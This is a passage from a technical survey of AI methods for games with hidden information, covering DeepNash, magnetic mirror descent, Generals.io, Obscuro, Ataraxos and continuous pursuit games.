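Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, announced that DeepNash had "mastered" the game and won 84% of its games against "the top expert human players" on Gravon. Sokota and colleagues dispute that description. They say most players had left Gravon by then, the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and DeepNash's opponents there were far below the top human level. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look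 for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games against people and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. De Boer had predicted that it would do very well at a world championship.

Sokota and colleagues have a stake in this question, because Ataraxos looks more impressive if DeepNash fell short. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. With so few games, the difference between 84% on Gravon and 68% at the championship could also be chance. The losses to the best players are more informative, and the Gravon results don't contradict them, because DeepNash's third place there is weak evidence of mastery if the strongest players aren't on the list. DeepNash played at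 a strong expert level and was far better than any earlier Stratego program, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it mastered the game.

### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD needs a separate loop to reach each fixed point. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simpler method called magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which applies a single rule over and over:

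π_{t+1} = argmax over π of [ Σₐ π(a) q_t(a) − α KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) ].

The first term favours moves with a high current value q_t. The second pulls the policy toward a reference ρ, which they call the magnet. The third keeps the new policy close to the last one, and the step size η sets how far it may move. The best policy has a closed form:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ π_t(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(η q_t(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη)).

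Suppose player 1 in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time and player 2 shows heads 70% of the time. Heads then earns player 1 an average of 0.4, and tails earns −0.4. With α and η both at 0.2 and a magnet that picks heads half the time, player 1 moves to 63.3% heads. Without the magnet, player 1 would move to 63.8%, and this small difference is enough to turn the outward drift into an inward spiral.

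Sokota and colleagues proved that the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step if η is at most α/L². In matching pennies L is 1, so these settings just meet the condition, and the divergence at least halves every 18 steps. Larger updates need stronger regularization to meet the condition. If α is zero, the policies can cycle or diverge at any step size.

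In games with several moves in sequence, the proof covers a version that updates a player's whole plan at once. Reinforcement learning programs instead apply the rule separately in each information set. That version has no proof, but it converged in all four small games the researchers tried.

With a fixed magnet, MMD has the problem of checking winning hands. A program can fix this by slowly reducing α or by letting the magnet follow the policy, as R-NaD does. On the same four games, both variants did about as well as CFR or better, though CFR+ did best. In Leduc hold'em, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 for the algorithm from the 2020 paper.

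### Do games with hidden information need special algorithms?

MMD looks a lot like an ordinary policy-gradient method, which has the AI play many games and makes a move more likely if it led to a better result than expected. The most popular such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits the size of each update and usually adds a bonus for randomness, so it has rough equivalents of all three terms in MMD. Yet researchers had long treated PPO as unsuitable for games with hidden information. It did badly in the 2022 tests of MMD, but Sokota and colleagues had tuned MMD's settings and left PPO's at their defaults.

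In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared algorithms on equal terms in five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, which is large enough to test a neural network properly but small enough for the researchers' program to calculate exact exploitability in under two minutes. Earlier studies had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games or compared programs by playing them against each other, which can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

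For each game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran each of the best five with ten new random seeds. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

| Algorithm | Based on | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | ordinary policy gradients | lowest overall, with little between them |
| R-NaD | regularization with a moving reference | sometimes close, usually higher |
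| NFSP | best replies to the average of past policies | sometimes close, usually higher |
| PSRO | best replies to an equilibrium mix of past policies | mostly high, with a few perfect runs in one Hex game |
| ESCHER | CFR | high in all five games |

The result is good evidence that PPO's bad reputation came from poor tuning. In particular, these games need a larger bonus for randomness than programmers normally use when there is no opponent. The result is weaker evidence that the other approaches are worse, because four of the five games are much alike and the study included only one version of each rival algorithm, although dozens exist. Early tests also suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues had predicted the outcome and tuned the rivals themselves, so they published every run and their code. R-NaD also ranks differently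 in a continuous game that a later section covers.

### Generals.io

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested the idea on a game that thousands of people play. In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. They see only the squares next to their own territory, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. Both move at the same time, every half second.

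Earlier programs for large video games needed more elaborate training. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at Dota 2, practised against past versions of itself and earned hand-designed rewards for progress during the game. Straka and colleagues used PPO with a bonus for randomness, a reward based only on winning or losing, and the current policy as the only opponent. Adding a penalty for moving away from the previous policy would have turned this into MMD, but training was stable without it. The run took seven days on four graphics processors.

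An untrained agent that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general, so it has nothing to learn from. Training therefore began with an easier game, in which the generals were 2 to 6 steps apart, and moved them to the full distance in stages.

The program that played people also used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies, but late in training the averaged network was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest one. The researchers also trained on only the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. Many positions are already decided and add little to training, and skipping them doubled the number of updates per day.

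The program ranked first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder, and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, which leaves no reasonable doubt that it was the stronger player in those games. It won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, who shares the highest rating any human reached in that period. Between equal players, a record at least that good would come up about 3% of the time. The ladder results are much stronger evidence than DeepNash's on Gravon because the program often played the best active players. They don't show how it would do against an opponent who had studied its policy, and part of its advantage at two moves a second may be that it never gets tired or distracted.

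The network has no separate part for guessing where the enemy general is, but it seems to have learned to guess anyway. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 patches and checked which one a particular component of the network focused on most. After first contact with the enemy, but before the general was visible, that patch contained the general 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess.

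### When the interesting positions are hard to reach

The trouble with distant generals reflects a weakness that these methods share. If a player must make a long series of correct moves before facing a strategic choice, self-play may rarely reach that choice. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) propose starting some training games in the middle, from positions that skilled players have reached. They tested this with regularized PPO on versions of small card games in which players must walk across a grid to make each move. With the same amount of computation, starting some games this way led to lower exploitability in games that were much harder to explore.

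In a game with hidden information, this shortcut can teach the wrong strategy. Suppose a program learns the bluffing game partly from positions in which A has just bet, taken from games between cautious people who had a winning hand nine times out of ten when they bet. Calling then loses B an average of 0.7 chips, so B learns to fold, and A can profit by bluffing every time. The starting positions have changed the odds that A holds a winning hand. Lanier and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the network an input that shows whether a game started from the beginning or the middle. The network can then learn a separate policy for games that start from the beginning, while still using the skills it learned in the others.

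## Search when hidden states are too many to list: Obscuro and Ataraxos

Search based on public belief states can't work in Stratego, where each player has over 10^33 possible arrangements. A computer that handled a billion of these a second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to go through them once, and a solver has to do that in every iteration. DeepMind (2022) called game-tree search "not sufficiently scalable for Stratego".

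Two later programs can search in games with this much hidden information. Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, leaves out most of the positions that a complete subgame would include. Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, draws a small sample of likely enemy arrangements from a neural network and uses it to adjust its policy for the current move.

### Positions linked by what players might think

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, which may have moved into an attack that its owner couldn't see.

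A player can usually list the positions that fit what they have seen. There are rarely more than a million, and in a sample of Obscuro's games the average was about 17,000. But a complete subgame must also include positions the player knows are impossible, because the opponent may not be able to rule them out.

For example, suppose a dealer gives players A and B consecutive whole numbers from 1 to 100, and A gets a 5. A knows that B has a 4 or a 6. But if B has a 6, B must allow for A having a 7, and with a 7, A would have to allow for B having an 8. So A's best play with a 5 depends on how B would play a 6, which depends on how A would play a 7, which depends on how B would play an 8, even though A knows that B doesn't have an 8. The same reasoning extends up to 100 and down to 1, so the complete subgame includes 99 pairs of numbers, although A considers only two of them possible.

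Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, call all the positions linked in this way the common-knowledge set. It contains at most 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player hold'em, but can contain about 4 × 10^18 positions in Fog of War chess. This can happen when the players have blocked all the pawns against each other and shuffled their other pieces around behind them. Each player then has about 2 × 10^9 possible arrangements, and the set includes every combination of the two. The links can also be very indirect. A computer search found two positions, each after only two moves by both sides, that are nine steps apart.

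### Cutting the chain

Zhang and Sandholm first published their answer, knowledge-limited subgame solving, in 2021. It keeps the positions consistent with what the program has observed, plus those that the opponent might consider possible in any of these positions. When A has a 5 in the number game, the solver keeps four pairs: 5 and 4, 5 and 6, 3 and 4, and 7 and 6. It drops the other 95, on the assumption that longer chains of "I think that you think" rarely matter in play.

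Some earlier programs for hidden-information chess simplified the problem by assuming that the opponent could see everything, which makes bluffing pointless. The knowledge-limited solver can bluff because it accounts for the opponent's uncertainty about the program's pieces.

The 2021 version kept the program's strategy fixed in the positions that only the opponent considers possible. In the number game, it would recalculate A's play with a 5 but keep the old strategy for a 3 or a 7. Obscuro recalculates A's play for all three numbers together.

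### How Obscuro chooses a move

Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game. On each turn, it continues from the tree that it built on its previous turn:

1. It lists every position that fits what it has seen. If fewer than 256 of these are in the old tree, it adds others from the list at random. In the added positions, it assumes that the opponent can see the whole board.
2. It solves the tree with a predictive version of CFR+, giving the opponent alternative payoffs as in safe subgame solving.
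3. While one processor thread solves the tree, two others add new positions to it.
4. When time runs out, it chooses among at most three of the most probable moves.

Obscuro grows its search tree much as Student of Games does, by following simulated lines of play to the tree's edge. In Student of Games, both players try unpromising moves in these simulations, but in Obscuro only one player explores at a time while the other follows the current strategy. Obscuro doesn't need to add positions that can arise only if both players make moves they would not choose, because those positions don't affect the equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm proved that, given unlimited time, this method approaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

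Obscuro evaluates new positions with Stockfish 14, a chess engine that assumes both players can see the whole board. These values don't depend on the players' beliefs, so they have the weakness that DeepStack's and ReBeL's networks were designed to avoid. Obscuro partly makes up for this by searching far ahead. With five seconds per move, its search tree contained about a million nodes and extended 10.7 moves on average, counting both players' moves.

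### The lost guarantee

Libratus's safe methods could ensure that a new strategy was no more exploitable than the blueprint. Obscuro has no such guarantee, partly because it drops some positions. In the reduced number game, the solver has dropped the pair 7 and 8, so A can have a 7 only when B has a 6. The solver therefore plays A's 7 as though A knew B's number, which can make it miscalculate what B would infer from A's moves. Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 paper includes a game in which knowledge-limited solving makes the strategy worse.

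It is also unclear what a guarantee would mean here. Obscuro's only blueprint is its strategy from the previous turn, which covers only part of the game and is often poor deep in the tree. Other researchers published a safe version of knowledge-limited solving in 2023, but Zhang and Sandholm rejected it because it keeps the new strategy close to the old one, which is a serious restriction if the old one is bad. Without a guarantee, the case for Obscuro's method rests on its results.

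### Obscuro against people and programs

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program, which Zhang and Sandholm published in 2021, counting draws as half a win. Against people with chess.com ratings from 1450 to 2006, it won 97 of 100 games. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who lost on purpose.

In August 2024, Obscuro played 20 games over two days against the top player on chess.com's Fog of War leaderboard, who was rated 2318. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, and the human could study the first ten games overnight. Running on a desktop computer with a six-core processor, Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4.

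Equal players would produce a result at least this lopsided about 1% of the time, so the match is good evidence that Obscuro was stronger than this player at this speed. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because the 95% interval for its winning rate runs from 56% to 94%. Fast games also favor computers, though people rarely play Fog of War chess more slowly.

Obscuro could have lost those four games without making a mistake, because even perfect play involves gambles. For example, Obscuro occasionally loses as Black in two moves, when White's queen attacks the king along a diagonal that Black can't see and Black doesn't defend. Always defending against this attack would worsen Black's results overall, because it would weaken Black's play in the games where the attack doesn't come.

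The table shows how Obscuro scored against versions of itself with one part changed.

| Change in the opponent | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|
| Simple count of pieces and visible squares in place of Stockfish's values | 81.9% |
| No limit of three moves, and no other limits on randomizing | 70.2% |
| Strategy fixed in positions that only the opponent considers possible | 58.0% |
| Both players explore when the tree grows | 53.3% |

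Stockfish's values mattered most, which limits how far the result carries over, because few games have such an engine. The search also helped, since the version with the simple count still scored 55.0% against the 2021 program. Doubling the thinking time helped less as the time grew. The program scored 56.4% with an eighth of a second against a copy with a sixteenth, but only 52.3% with 16 seconds against a copy with 8.

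Zhang and Sandholm describe Fog of War chess as having the most hidden information of any turn-based zero-sum game in which an AI has become superhuman. Ataraxos's results in Stratego, which has more hidden information, have since made that claim out of date. Obscuro's method would not work directly in Stratego, because it keeps a list of every possible position in memory and Stratego has too many to list.

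### Two networks that learn together

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford built Ataraxos. They posted their paper in 2025, and it appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

Ataraxos learned from self-play without any human games. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a move network then plays the game. Both networks learn from the results of the same games, which start from the setup network's arrangements. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the setup network with random arrangements, training made much less progress. Random setups are weak, and training on them also prepared the move network for arrangements its opponents were unlikely to use.

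The move network's input records how each piece has behaved, including whether it has threatened an enemy piece, fled from one or passed up a chance to attack. Ataraxos can therefore learn the kind of inference during training that DeepNash's developers coded by hand.

### Large steps early, small steps late

Ataraxos trains with a neural-network relative of magnetic mirror descent, the method from the previous section that pulls the policy toward a fixed reference policy, or magnet. For moves, the magnet is a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. A weaker pull allows better play but requires smaller updates to keep training stable.

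Sokota and colleagues therefore reduce both the weight of the pull and the learning rate, which limits the size of each update, over time. In training round n, the weight of the pull is 0.05/n^0.3. The learning rate stays at its maximum for about the first 2,300 of about 42,000 rounds, then falls to a twentieth of that maximum.

The last column of the table gives the probability that the pull alone would leave a settled policy choosing the worse of two moves that the magnet picks equally often. The worse move is worse by 0.02, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, so playing it in 100 games turns one win into a loss on average.

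| Round | Weight of the pull | Learning rate, relative to the start | Worse move's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 1 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 42,000 | 0.0021 | 0.05 | 0.006% |

When Sokota and colleagues reduced the pull too slowly, the network's play remained underdeveloped. Reducing it too quickly made the network improve fast at first, but it soon stopped randomizing, which left it unable to learn much more and often easy to exploit.

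### Training on the moves that mattered

After each batch of games, Ataraxos estimates every move's advantage, which is how much better or worse the game went after the move than the network had predicted. It then trains on only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and skips any smaller than 0.01 in size. Straka and colleagues used a similar filter for Generals.io.

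The filter made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. Although it discarded most of the data, the program also learned more from the same number of games and reached a higher final level. Sokota and colleagues have no explanation for this yet. The setup network trains on all its arrangements.

### A network that guesses the hidden pieces

After self-play ended, Sokota and colleagues trained a third network, the belief network, on games between copies of the finished program. It takes as input what one player can see and learns to predict the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces, which the training program can look up. It has 57 million parameters, more than twice as many as the other two networks combined.

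The belief network never lists all the arrangements. It names the hidden pieces one at a time, and each guess takes the earlier ones into account:

P(h₁, …, hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂ | h₁, x) · … · P(hₙ | h₁, …, hₙ₋₁, x),

where x is what the player has seen and h₁ to hₙ are the identities of the hidden pieces. Suppose that one of two hidden pieces is the marshal and the other is a scout, with equal chances either way. If the network guessed each piece separately, half its guesses would contain two marshals or two scouts. By guessing in order, it can name the first piece at random and then give the second the remaining identity. A single pass through the pieces produces one complete arrangement, and the program can draw as many as it needs.

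People reach positions that are rare in self-play. To help the network play well in them, the researchers randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard technique for making a network less dependent on the details of its training data.

### Search as one more training step

Libratus and DeepStack searched for an equilibrium of a whole subgame. Before moving, Ataraxos only estimates how one training update, based on a great deal of data from the current position, would change its policy, and then makes that change. Sokota and colleagues call this update equivalence. Since the search copies a training step, it should improve the policy for the same reasons that training does.

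Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network and tries every legal move against each of them. With 20 legal moves, it samples about 50 arrangements, for 1,000 simulated lines of play in all. In each line, the move network chooses the next 39 moves for both sides and then estimates the outcome. The value q(a) of a move a is the average of its estimates. Because Ataraxos tests every move against the same arrangements, a lucky or unlucky sample affects all the moves alike.

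The new probabilities are

π(a) ∝ [ exp(q(a)) · ρ(a)^0.002 · π₀(a)^0.02 ]^(1/0.022),

where π₀ is the move network's policy and ρ is the magnet. The weights 0.02 and 0.002 multiply the KL penalties for moving away from each of them, and 0.022 is their sum.

Suppose the network plays one move with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, the magnet treats them equally, and the simulations put the second move ahead by 0.02. The magnet cancels out, and the logarithm of the odds in favour of the second move is

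[ 0.02 + 0.02 · log(0.4/0.6) ] / 0.022 ≈ 0.54.

The odds are therefore e^0.54, or about 1.72 to 1, and the new probabilities are about 0.37 and 0.63. The move to which the network gave the lower probability now has the higher one, but the search still plays both moves often.

Without the penalty for leaving the network's policy, the same calculation would give odds of e^10 to 1, and Ataraxos would play the second move almost every time. This would be risky where good play requires mixing moves. In the first section's bluffing game, for example, a tiny error in the estimates could turn a balanced policy into one that always bluffs.

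The belief network assumes that the opponent plays as Ataraxos does, which a human opponent may not. But the search, like training, estimates the values that moves would have in self-play, so an unusual opponent doesn't make those values wrong. The update can also be larger than in training, because it affects only one decision and so can't damage play elsewhere, and because the 1,000 simulations give better estimates.

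### What the search adds

Sokota and colleagues tested the search by changing one part at a time. The table gives the results in Elo points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| Full search | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| Search without the pull toward the magnet | 2174 (2138–2215) |
| Search assuming the opponent placed and moved pieces at random | 2148 (2108–2188) |
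| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1733 (1701–1761) |

The full search added 123 points, or a score of about 67% against the network alone. Without the penalty that ties it to the network, the search was much worse than no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then adapts to quirks of the move network, which plays both sides in the simulations, and that other opponents don't share these quirks.

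Learned beliefs added about 70 points over random ones. The intervals overlap slightly, but a difference that large would be unlikely by chance. Search with random beliefs was still better than no search, so looking ahead accounts for much of the benefit and guessing the pieces well accounts for the rest. The gain from the magnet is less certain.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the four-time world champion who had beaten DeepNash. Niemeijer has won 15 Dutch championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings, more than anyone else. They played on Strategus, the main website for competitive Stratego, with 15 minutes per player plus three seconds a move. Ataraxos averaged 1.26 seconds per move.

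The organizers spread the games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare. They told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, so a weakness found in one game would still be there in the next. Vincent de Boer, who had helped develop DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Niemeijer received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two players were equal, Ataraxos would do this well in the games that weren't drawn less than once in 3,800 matches. That calculation assumes the games were independent. They weren't, because Niemeijer could learn from each one, but that should have helped him, so the evidence that Ataraxos was the stronger player is very good. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's online archive, has all 20 games.

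In August 2025, Ataraxos also played 40 demonstration games against people attending the Stratego World Championship, winning 38 and losing 2. These opponents varied in strength, so the result mainly shows that the program could handle many styles of play. DeepNash played different people at the 2023 championship, so the two programs' results aren't directly comparable.

Players noticed that Ataraxos put strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and more often left its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It surrounded the flag with bombs only about two-thirds of the time. It used some bluffs sparingly but made others that people consider far too risky. When it was behind, it stalled and pestered its opponent in ways that some players find rude.

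### A few thousand dollars of computation

Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 H100 graphics processors, and its belief network trained for four days on four H100s. Sokota and colleagues estimate the cost at under $8,000 at 2025 prices. They also estimate that self-play used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash, 1/30 as many games and 1/100 as many training examples.

The cost ratio is rough because it depends on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long the training took and which chips it used. It also leaves out the experiments that came before the final runs. Part of the saving came from newer hardware and a simulator designed to update about 10 million boards a second. But neither explains why Ataraxos needed only about 163 million games, so it must have learned much more from each game than DeepNash did.

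### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The team also tried the method on three other games. One was Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Ataraxos played 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion. The belief network wasn't ready when the tests began, so the first three series used the move network alone.

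| Opponent | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | no search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | no search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | no search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The combined result is strong evidence that Ataraxos was better than these players. Its narrow win over Niemeijer without search could easily be luck, but its win with search is much more convincing. The improvement between the two series is too small to prove that search helped, although Niemeijer had the advantage in the second series of having already faced the same setup network.

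In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and work together to build stacks worth up to 25 points in total. Ataraxos set new records for every number of players from two to five. The table shows how often a team of its copies got a perfect score over 10,000 games.

| Players | No search | All players search | Average score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 77.5% | 24.65 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 89.9% | 24.86 |
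| 4 | 68.5% | 88.4% | 24.85 |
| 5 | 26.8% | 58.1% | 24.41 |

Search helped most with five players, and each additional player who searched improved the result. For two players, setting the record took about a hundredth of the computation used for the previous one. But the players were copies of the same system and shared its conventions. As DORA's failure in Diplomacy showed, a system that plays well with copies of itself may not play well with people.

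Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, races two cooperating peasants to run out of cards first. Averaged over both roles, Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the best earlier program, by 0.199 points per deal, with a standard error of 0.015. Without search, the margin was 0.152. Ataraxos did not play people in this game, so the result shows only that it was better than earlier programs.

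### What limits the method

Extra computation eventually stops helping because the search updates the policy only once. Longer simulations and larger samples only improve the estimates of the moves' values used in that update. An equilibrium solver, by contrast, can keep improving its strategy for as long as it runs. Sokota and colleagues suggest removing the single-update limit by combining their search with ideas from knowledge-limited subgame solving.

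Nobody has computed how exploitable Ataraxos is. Niemeijer seriously tried to find weaknesses in his 20 games, but a person can test only a few ideas in that many games, and a worst-case opponent would know the program's whole policy. The proofs for magnetic mirror descent don't cover a program like this.

Ataraxos has also not been compared directly with DeepNash, whose code no longer works. Their results against older Stratego programs don't show which is stronger, because Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five such programs and DeepNash did about as well against those it faced.

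Finally, the method needs a fast and accurate simulator for the billions of moves in training and the 1,000 lines of play before each move. Stratego's rules are fixed and simple to program, unlike those of a negotiation or a financial market. According to MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, the team argues that this difference is smaller than it looks, because work on any real problem starts with a simplified model. That is true, but a policy trained in such a model can be only as reliable as the model.

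## Why continuous physical games are hard for these solvers

The programs described so far choose from a list of moves, in games whose rules a computer can follow exactly. A drone chasing another drone has no such list, because it can run each motor at any speed within a range and change that speed at any instant. No-limit poker comes closest, since a bet can be almost any amount, but a poker player chooses a single number only a few times per hand.

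### Games in continuous time

Mathematicians model such a contest as a differential game. The state x describes the physical situation, for example the positions and velocities of both players. Player 1 steers with a control u and player 2 with a control v. The state equation gives the resulting motion:

dx/dt = f(x, u, v).

When the game ends at time T, player 1 pays player 2

J = g(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ l(x, u, v) dt.

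The final cost g depends on where the game ends. The running cost l accumulates along the way, as fuel use does.

Suppose a pursuer can run at 10 metres per second and an evader at 8, and both can turn instantly. Let x be the evader's position relative to the pursuer, so that dx/dt = v − u. There is no running cost, and the final cost is the distance between them. The pursuer should run straight at the evader, who should run straight away, so the gap closes by 2 metres every second. If they start 50 metres apart with 10 seconds left, they finish 30 metres apart. In general, the value of the game is

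V(t, x) = max( |x| − 2(T − t), 0 ).

In harder games, the value comes from working backwards. Over a short time τ, player 1 pays τ·l and the state moves by τ·f, so

V(t, x) ≈ minᵤ maxᵥ [ τ l(x, u, v) + V(t + τ, x + τ f(x, u, v)) ].

As τ shrinks to zero, this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

−∂V/∂t = minᵤ maxᵥ [ ∇V · f(x, u, v) + l(x, u, v) ], with V(T, x) = g(x).

The gradient ∇V shows how the value changes as the state changes. In the chase, if the evader is too far away to be caught in the time left, the gradient is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the pursuer to the evader. The evader's best control adds 8 to the bracket and the pursuer's subtracts 10, so the right side is −2. The left side is also −2, because at a fixed distance the value rises by 2 metres every second.

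In the equation, player 2 chooses v after seeing u. Isaacs' condition requires that swapping the order of maximizing and minimizing give the same number, so that it doesn't matter who chooses first. The condition holds in the chase because the two players' contributions are added together. It would fail if player 1 were penalized whenever both players steered to the same side, because whoever chose second could always win.

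Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* that under this condition, a game with no hidden information has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Any need to bluff therefore comes from hidden information.

Even without hidden information, the equation is hard to solve on a computer. If each of two players has a position and a velocity in two dimensions, the state has eight numbers. A grid with 100 values for each number has 10^16 points.

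### The number of paths

Hidden information makes this worse. A chess program can treat two sequences of moves that reach the same position as one. With hidden information, a solver may have to keep them separate, because a player's moves are evidence of what that player knows. If each player has U possible moves at each of K steps, the game tree has U^(2K) paths.

Suppose each player controls acceleration in two directions and a program allows ten values for each direction, so U = 100. The table shows how the tree grows.

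| Values per direction | Directions | Time steps | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 10^40 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 10^52 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 10^60 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 10^80 |

Halving the time step squares the number of paths. One of the racing drones described below issues 500 commands a second. At that rate, a ten-second chase between two players who each choose among 100 moves at every step would have 10^20,000 paths.

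The computation that counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) needs grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the computation for magnetic mirror descent and related algorithms grows only with the logarithm of that number, according to Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025) in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*. But they add that these results assume an equilibrium that gives every move some probability. Under Isaacs' condition, the equilibrium usually puts all the probability on one move or a few.

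### Beliefs about a continuous world

A poker program needs only 1,326 probabilities for an opponent's hand, but a program playing a pursuit game can need millions for an opponent's position and velocity. Suppose the pursuer loses sight of the evader for five seconds. The evader could now be anywhere within 40 metres of its last known position, an area of about 5,000 square metres. Dividing this into one-metre squares gives 5,000 possible positions. If the evader has momentum, its velocity matters too, and allowing ten speeds along each of two axes brings the total to 500,000. Using ten-centimetre squares raises the total to 50 million.

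The safe re-solving used by Libratus and DeepStack needs a value for every private state the opponent might be in. A belief network like the one in Ataraxos could sample the evader's position instead of listing every possibility, but the samples don't provide those values.

Poker also separates public information cleanly from private information. Two drones that track each other by camera have slightly different measurements, and neither knows exactly what the other measured. Almost nothing is strictly public, so a subgame defined by public information can include nearly the whole game.

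### Physics as an obstacle

All these programs learn or search by trying huge numbers of moves, which is quick in a game with rules as simple as Stratego's. Accurately simulating air flow or colliding bodies is much slower, and the real friction or wind may be unknown.

Simplifying a simulator can make it faster, but it can also remove the hidden information. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) gives the example of a dogfight simulator that shows each aircraft the complete situation, not just what its own sensors could detect.

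### Choosing from a grid

The simplest workaround is to allow only selected values of each control, as poker programs do with bet sizes. An algorithm such as CFR then keeps its guarantee, but only for the simplified game.

In a game where each player moves once, if rounding a move to the nearest grid point never changes the payoff by more than ε, a player can gain at most ε by leaving the grid. This bound is of little use when a tiny change in a move can turn a hit into a miss. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of controls, as Martin and Sandholm (2022) point out in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*.

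A coarse grid can make even basic control difficult. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that simulated cars struggled to stay aligned with the road because the simulator's default steering angles were too sharp. They replaced some of them with smaller angles, for a total of 13 angles and 7 accelerations, or 91 combinations. Choosing the angles required knowing which values mattered, as choosing bet sizes does in poker.

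### Improving continuous moves directly

Martin and Sandholm avoid the grid by having a neural network output the move directly. To improve the network, they need to know how its payoff changes with its parameters, but many games don't provide this information. For example, if a shot misses by three metres, aiming slightly closer still scores zero.

Their method makes small random changes to the parameters and compares the results. If θ stands for a player's parameters, z for a random direction, σ for the size of the change and F for the payoff, the estimate is

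[ F(θ + σz) − F(θ − σz) ] · z / (2σ).

Averaging this over many random directions gives a pseudo-gradient, which is the slope of a smoothed version of the payoff. Each player repeatedly moves its own parameters in the direction that seems to improve its payoff. The basic method tests each player's changes separately, so the number of games needed per update grows with the number of players. Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, avoid this growth by changing all the players' parameters at once.

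A network that always gives the same output for the same input can't bluff. Martin and Sandholm therefore add random numbers to the input, and the network learns to turn them into a suitable mixture of moves. They tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game where two players divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. With three battlefields, a network without random input did badly, and one random number helped only slightly. With two or more, it played well, because two numbers determine how a player divides a fixed total among three battlefields.

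Simultaneous updates of this kind have been proven to converge only in certain classes of games. Most of the test games have only one move per player and little or no hidden information. The joint-perturbation method performed poorly when Ghimire and colleagues tested it on a homing game with a secret target.

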